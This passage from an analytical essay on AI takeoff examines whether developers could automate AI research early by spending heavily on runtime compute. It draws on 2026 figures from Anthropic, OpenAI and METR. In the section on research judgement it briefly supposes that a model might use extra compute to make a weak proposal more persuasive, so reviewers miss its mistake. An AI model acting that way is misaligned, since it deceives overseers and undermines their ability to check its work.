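| 1,000 times, the most that a 3 OOM limit allows | 10²³ | 0.19 |
| 1 million times | 10²⁶ | 0 |

To close the whole gap, runtime compute would have to replace 6 orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite for the multiplication, expect it to replace at most half that many on most tasks. A model trained with much less compute therefore can't be expected to match a frontier model in general, even with a lot of runtime compute. The test also favors runtime compute, because long reasoning helps more with solving problems than with predicting ordinary text, which is what loss measures.

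The argument that the gap eventually narrows holds up better. If the largest companies also tripled runtime compute per answer every year and the small developer didn't, then with full multiplication the gap would peak at about 0.30 instead of 0.20, but it would start to narrow after 2.7 years instead of 3.3. With a 3 OOM limit, the companies would exhaust this extra advantage after about six years. A limited range therefore makes it harder for the small developer to catch up through runtime compute, but it also limits how far a rich company can pull ahead that way.

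Models with a small gap in loss can still differ importantly in ability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens well. They are also unsure whether their conclusion applies to models that learn new skills through reinforcement learning, or to contests in which a slight advantage is enough to win most games.

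Elsewhere in the paper, a user with a fixed budget per token can afford larger models as running them gets cheaper. If the cost falls tenfold, the user can run a model ten times larger, which took about 100 times more compute to train. Runtime compute doesn't replace training compute here, because the user relies on somebody else's larger training run.

### The models side by side

| Model | Modelling choice | What more deployed compute does |
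|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, main version | Fixed threshold | Adds AI workers |
| Full Takeoff Model, tradeoff on | Limited exchange | Adds AI workers or makes harder tasks possible |
| GATE | Limited exchange, up to 2.5 OOM of training by default | Adds AI workers or makes harder tasks possible; speeds up research only through money |
| AI Futures Model | Fixed threshold for each coding task | Adds coding labour for AI research |
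| Cunningham and colleagues | Full multiplication, mainly used for small changes | Adds AI researchers, each worth more if the model is better |
| *Meek Models* | Full multiplication | Has the same effect as more training compute |

One reason to use a fixed threshold is that estimates of the threshold are so uncertain. GATE's range for the training compute needed to automate everything runs from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far wider than any plausible exchange between training and runtime compute. A fixed threshold also avoids counting runtime compute twice when the threshold comes from tests of models that already reason at length. But it rules out getting a model to do harder tasks by letting it use more runtime compute, which developers have done repeatedly. It therefore can't represent a period in which AI can do a job but costs far more than a person.

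Measurements from board games to reasoning models best fit a limited tradeoff between training and runtime compute. A model with this limit can also represent the early period when a capability requires a lot of runtime compute. But it needs two more numbers, both of which should vary between tasks. Most of the evidence for them comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's study, which predates reasoning models.

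Full multiplication makes the mathematics much simpler, and for small changes in the middle of the exchange range it is about as accurate as a limited exchange. It is therefore accurate enough for asking whether progress is currently speeding up. Over many orders of magnitude, it has little support outside tasks with easily checked answers, and it can fail even on those tasks, as it did for the Pythia models on CodeContests.

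## Automating AI research early by running models at high cost

A takeoff model in which training compute and runtime compute can be traded to a limited extent allows for a period when AI can do a job but costs far more than a person. Such a period would matter most for AI research, because the companies that own the best models also employ the researchers. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that companies could speed up their own AI research by running much more capable versions of the models they sell at a small scale.

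The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer can run its best model at a cost that almost no customer would pay.
2. On research tasks, the extra runtime compute replaces some training compute.
3. AI research is valuable enough to the developer to justify the cost.
4. A developer could therefore automate research before the same ability is cheap or public.

### What a developer can afford

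A developer with only a handful of questions can use almost any amount of runtime compute on each. Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that a model answering only one question could write trillions of tokens before the developer's total compute changed appreciably. His rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With a third of the training compute, the developer could give each of a thousand questions 10 billion tokens, 10 million times the usual amount. Known methods would stop making good use of the extra tokens long before that.

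Research involves far more than a thousand questions, so ongoing spending is a better test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of runtime compute a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. These figures use API prices, the per-token rates that outside programmers pay, so anyone with enough money can buy similar amounts. Few employers, though, would spend $1.75 million a year on AI tools for each employee.

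The cost to OpenAI itself depends on how scarce its chips are. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, internal use costs little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting for capacity, OpenAI also gives up the revenue it would have earned from them.

Spending per researcher can be high even if each AI worker is cheap. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The two percentiles imply average spending of at least $940 a day per researcher, or about $38 per hour of agent time. The true average could be far higher if a few people use agents very heavily. But $38 is well below the $120 an hour that Ord gives for a human software engineer, so these figures are compatible with many fairly cheap workers. The early-automation argument instead requires workers that each use enough compute to do what an ordinary run of the model can't.

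### Whether research is worth the price

If a developer moves a tenth of its research compute from experiments to AI workers, the workers must make the remaining nine tenths at least 11% more productive for the move to be worthwhile. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and a tenth of that would pay for about 230 people to use agents as heavily as OpenAI's 90th percentile. An 11% gain doesn't seem hard to achieve, but it has to come from better research, not just more code.

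Some research is already cheap to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes nine AI agents that worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. Problems with a numerical score suit agents well, because they can try an idea, check the score and try again.

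Models can solve problems like this one on an ordinary budget. A developer would run them at exceptional cost for tasks they can't solve that way, and many of those tasks are hard to score. The premise that research is worth the price is therefore the easiest of the three to accept, so long as the extra runtime compute works.

### Which parts of research the exchange reaches

Reproducing a published result is among the easiest research tasks to check. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can do this when given the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

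Longer, more open-ended tasks have been harder for AI agents. Tom's Hardware reports that on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, the best agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the humans pulled ahead at eight hours. Newer agents would probably keep their lead for longer. The result is still relevant to trading training compute against runtime compute, because the humans gained more from the extra time than the agents did.

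Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on something closer to real research. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be unusually demanding about their own questions. But if the agents didn't fail because of engineering, a larger engineering budget wouldn't have made the results acceptable.

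OpenAI's figures also show that its agents do much more building than planning. The company sorted the agents' tokens by type of research work, from choosing what to work on to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens. This could be because agents plan badly, because planning takes few tokens, or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

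Runtime compute probably replaces training compute for some parts of research and hardly at all for others. The argument for early automation can still hold, because AI could speed up research without automating all of it. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked how large this speedup might be before full automation. For research that is mostly engineering, it seems reasonable to assume that runtime compute can save one order of magnitude of training compute. Saving two would require good tests or scores for most of the work.

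### How many months the exchange buys

If runtime compute replaces x OOM of training compute, the developer reaches a capability early by the time that effective training compute takes to grow by x OOM:

lead in months = 12x / log₁₀(g × a)

Here g is the factor by which training compute grows each year, and a is the yearly gain from better algorithms. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 15 a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude.

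| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute, OOM a year | Lead from 1 OOM | Lead from 2 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.18 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 0.95 | 13 months | 25 months |
| 5-fold | 9-fold | 1.65 | 7 months | 15 months |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 0.60 | 20 months | 40 months |
| None | 3-fold | 0.48 | 25 months | 50 months |

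Ord thinks that growth in training compute has slowed since 2024, which would lengthen the lead. In the row with a ninefold gain, algorithms improve at twice the usual pace, so ordinary models catch up sooner and the lead shrinks. The last row could describe a chip shortage or a legal cap on the size of training runs. Such a cap would make running models at high cost more valuable to a developer that wanted to keep advancing.

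A developer that always runs its models at high cost stays about ten months ahead of ordinary use, but the lead doesn't grow unless the extra capability speeds up its research. A forecast based on the trend in time horizons already includes part of this lead.

A longer lead also means fewer workers. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The next table shows how many workers the same chips could support if Anthropic gave each worker more compute, assuming the 30,000 use an ordinary amount now.

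| Training compute saved | Lead at 1.18 OOM a year | Workers, at an exchange rate of 1.4 | Workers, at an exchange rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 OOM | 5 months | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 OOM | 10 months | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 1.5 OOM | 15 months | 240 | 950 |
| 2 OOM | 20 months | 50 | 300 |

Twelve hundred capable workers could make a great difference to a research department, but fifty could take on only its hardest problems. Many of the 30,000 agents probably reason at length already. If so, Anthropic has less room left to substitute runtime compute for training compute, and the table rows with long leads may be out of reach.

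### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026

The most detailed figures come from the developers. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced an R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) explains the levels. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no person involved.

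By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5. Anthropic's own models assigned these levels.

The share of work at AL4 doesn't measure how much time AI saves. If AI removed all the human time from the 26% of work that it leads and changed nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. If AI also halved the time for the 64% or so of work at AL3, research would go about 2.4 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest remaining steps come to limit the whole process. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

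A newer figure comes from METR, an outside organization that examined Anthropic's research in October. It found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). More chips and staff may account for some of the speedup.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence for this finding that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, METR's judgement deserves more weight than surveys in which staff estimate their own productivity. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's survey of model use provided little evidence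 about overall risk, because of the survey's sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on the company's own measurements, and the definition allows for considerable human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly notes that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

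OpenAI and Ramez Naam disagree about whether the agents are getting better at these tasks. OpenAI says that success rates generally rose from January to July across several lengths of task. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The results don't measure ability cleanly, because researchers gave agents more complex work as the year went on, and the time a person would need for a task captures only part of its difficulty.

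The success rates also exclude every task whose outcome OpenAI's automated classifier couldn't determine. Tasks that depend on research judgement are probably overrepresented among those, so the figures may mainly describe the work that is easiest to check, where more runtime compute helps most.

Neither company has published a direct test of the early-automation argument. Such a test would run one model on the same research tasks at several runtime budgets, including very large ones, and compare the results with those of a model trained on ten times more compute.

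### Research judgement and the people who check it

A developer can pay for a thousand research proposals, but someone still has to recognise the good one, and cheap verifiers do little to help. If research advances mainly through judgement, running models at high cost would speed up the easier work but barely change the pace of discovery.

Developers employ some of the people best qualified to judge, but those people can read little of what the models produce. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents gives an idea of the proportions, although its purpose is security. Raj reports that the system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and escalates about 50 to humans.

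AI workers that each use more compute could ease this problem. If the extra compute makes each proposal more likely to be right, a researcher with an hour to review proposals gets more from ten of them than from 250 that took the same total compute to write. A company limited by human review therefore has a reason to prefer a few expensive workers. But a model might also use the compute to make a weak proposal more persuasive, which would make its mistake harder for reviewers to see.

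### AI workers and experiments on the same chips

Every chip that runs an AI worker could run an experiment instead. Suppose a developer uses 10% of its research chips for AI workers and 90% for experiments. If it gives each worker 25 times as much compute, which saves 1 OOM of training compute at an exchange rate of 1.4, keeping all the workers would take 2.5 times as many research chips as it has. If it assigns half of those chips to workers, it can run a fifth as many workers as before, and its experiments lose 44% of their compute. The remaining workers have to be good enough to make up for both losses.

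OpenAI's experience in August suggests that research chips can usually be put to another use. On August 7, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI says compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks diminish. It reports that researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown a lot.

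The competition is more serious when a worker uses more compute for each experiment. Even with a very small training run, testing a thousand-token proposal from a 70-billion-parameter model takes over 8,000 times as much compute as writing it. Thinking 25 times longer about the proposal would use only 0.3% as much compute as testing it, which is well worth it if it avoids one wasted run in a hundred. But an agent that writes 10 million tokens while it builds and debugs the experiment already uses slightly more compute than the training run, and writing 25 times as many tokens would use as much compute as about 29 such runs.

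A developer should therefore spend heavily on runtime compute for short, important decisions and little on routine engineering. However, there is less evidence that extra runtime compute helps with these decisions than with any other part of research.

Sceptics raise the same limit in more general terms. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article on recursive self-improvement, cites Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, who sees "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles. Running models at high cost might relieve the data shortage if it produces good text and worked solutions to train on, but it makes the compute shortage worse.

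### Slow thinkers in small numbers

Long reasoning also takes time. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and warns that systems which depend on more runtime compute may be slower than people. If a chain of reasoning is 25 times longer, an AI worker that was 10 times faster than a person becomes 2.5 times slower than a person, while one that was 100 times faster is still 4 times faster. Saving 2 OOM of training compute requires chains about 630 times longer, so even the faster worker would be about 6 times slower than a person.

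Running separate attempts on separate chips avoids this delay. The delay also matters less when the work has to wait for experiments anyway. If a model spends two days planning a two-week training run, the project grows from 14 days to 16. A two-day wait would be far too slow for debugging, where a person might try twenty fixes in an afternoon.

Using more compute per copy also limits how many copies can run, which matters most for automating the whole economy. Amodei estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If each copy used 100 times the usual compute, the same chips could run only tens of thousands. That is very few for an economy, but still more than the roughly 20,000 AI software researchers in Davidson's estimate.

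### An earlier start to takeoff

If the premises hold for much of AI research, AI starts to speed up that research about ten months sooner for each OOM of training compute saved. If these early AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic progress for those ten months, the developer would gain an extra 0.4 OOM of effective compute, adding another four months to this head start.

Using costly AI workers earlier may not double research progress. In the example with a fixed supply of chips, they reduced the compute for experiments by 44%, which could cancel the benefit of better ideas. If models lack a skill that research requires, automation has to wait for a better-trained model. Part of the work still seems more likely than not to be automated early, since researchers already find it worth spending thousands of dollars a day on agents. Whether research as a whole can be automated early depends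 on the models' judgement, and the two rejected papers are a bad sign about that.

### A more gradual rise

Using extra runtime compute to automate research early would make AI workers arrive gradually. In the example with 30,000 agents, 1,200 could do a given research task at the start, and the number would grow to 30,000 over ten months as better-trained models needed less extra compute. Without this tradeoff, no agents could do the task until the ten months had passed, and then all 30,000 could.

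Ord expects high running costs to reduce the initial impact of human-level AI. If such a system costs less than human labour, its owner can immediately deploy it at a profit and use the profits to buy chips for more copies. A cost above that of human labour would delay this feedback loop, so safety researchers could study the system and policymakers could see it demonstrated before it had transformed the economy.

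A 25-fold increase in ten months is still fast, though slower than an overnight jump. The rise could also be faster than that, because companies can train new models on the output of costly ones, and if this distillation works well, the expensive period may be short. The main uncertainty is how much the first workers would speed up AI research. If 1,200 of them are enough to speed it up substantially, takeoff could be slow in its first months and then faster than it would otherwise have been, because the research would have produced better algorithms by the time workers became cheap.

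### A wider gap between internal and public capability

A company can have more capable AI than the public because it has an unreleased model, or because it spends more on running a model than its customers do. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before release, and the extra spending on running it is worth ten months of AI progress. On the day before release, its researchers would be using AI 13 months ahead of what ordinary users have.

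Ord points out that a company could greatly improve its leading models without anyone outside knowing. The EU AI Act's duties based on training compute apply only when a model is placed on the European market. The public and policymakers couldn't try an unreleased model themselves, so its eventual release would come as more of a shock, even if progress inside the company had been gradual.

Customers can close part of the gap by paying for the highest reasoning setting, or by sampling many answers and checking them. In the example, a customer who matched the developer's spending would be only three months behind. The gap due to cost is therefore widest between the developer and ordinary users, and it narrows as prices fall. A developer can maintain this gap by declining to sell its most expensive settings, or by building research tools that outsiders don't have.

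Disclosure could help outsiders learn what developers' AI can do, even if they can't match it. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. For now, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026) from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Regulators could ask developers how their best internal model performs at the largest runtime budget they have tried. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for runtime compute, but a test at a customer's budget would miss abilities that only the developer can afford to use.
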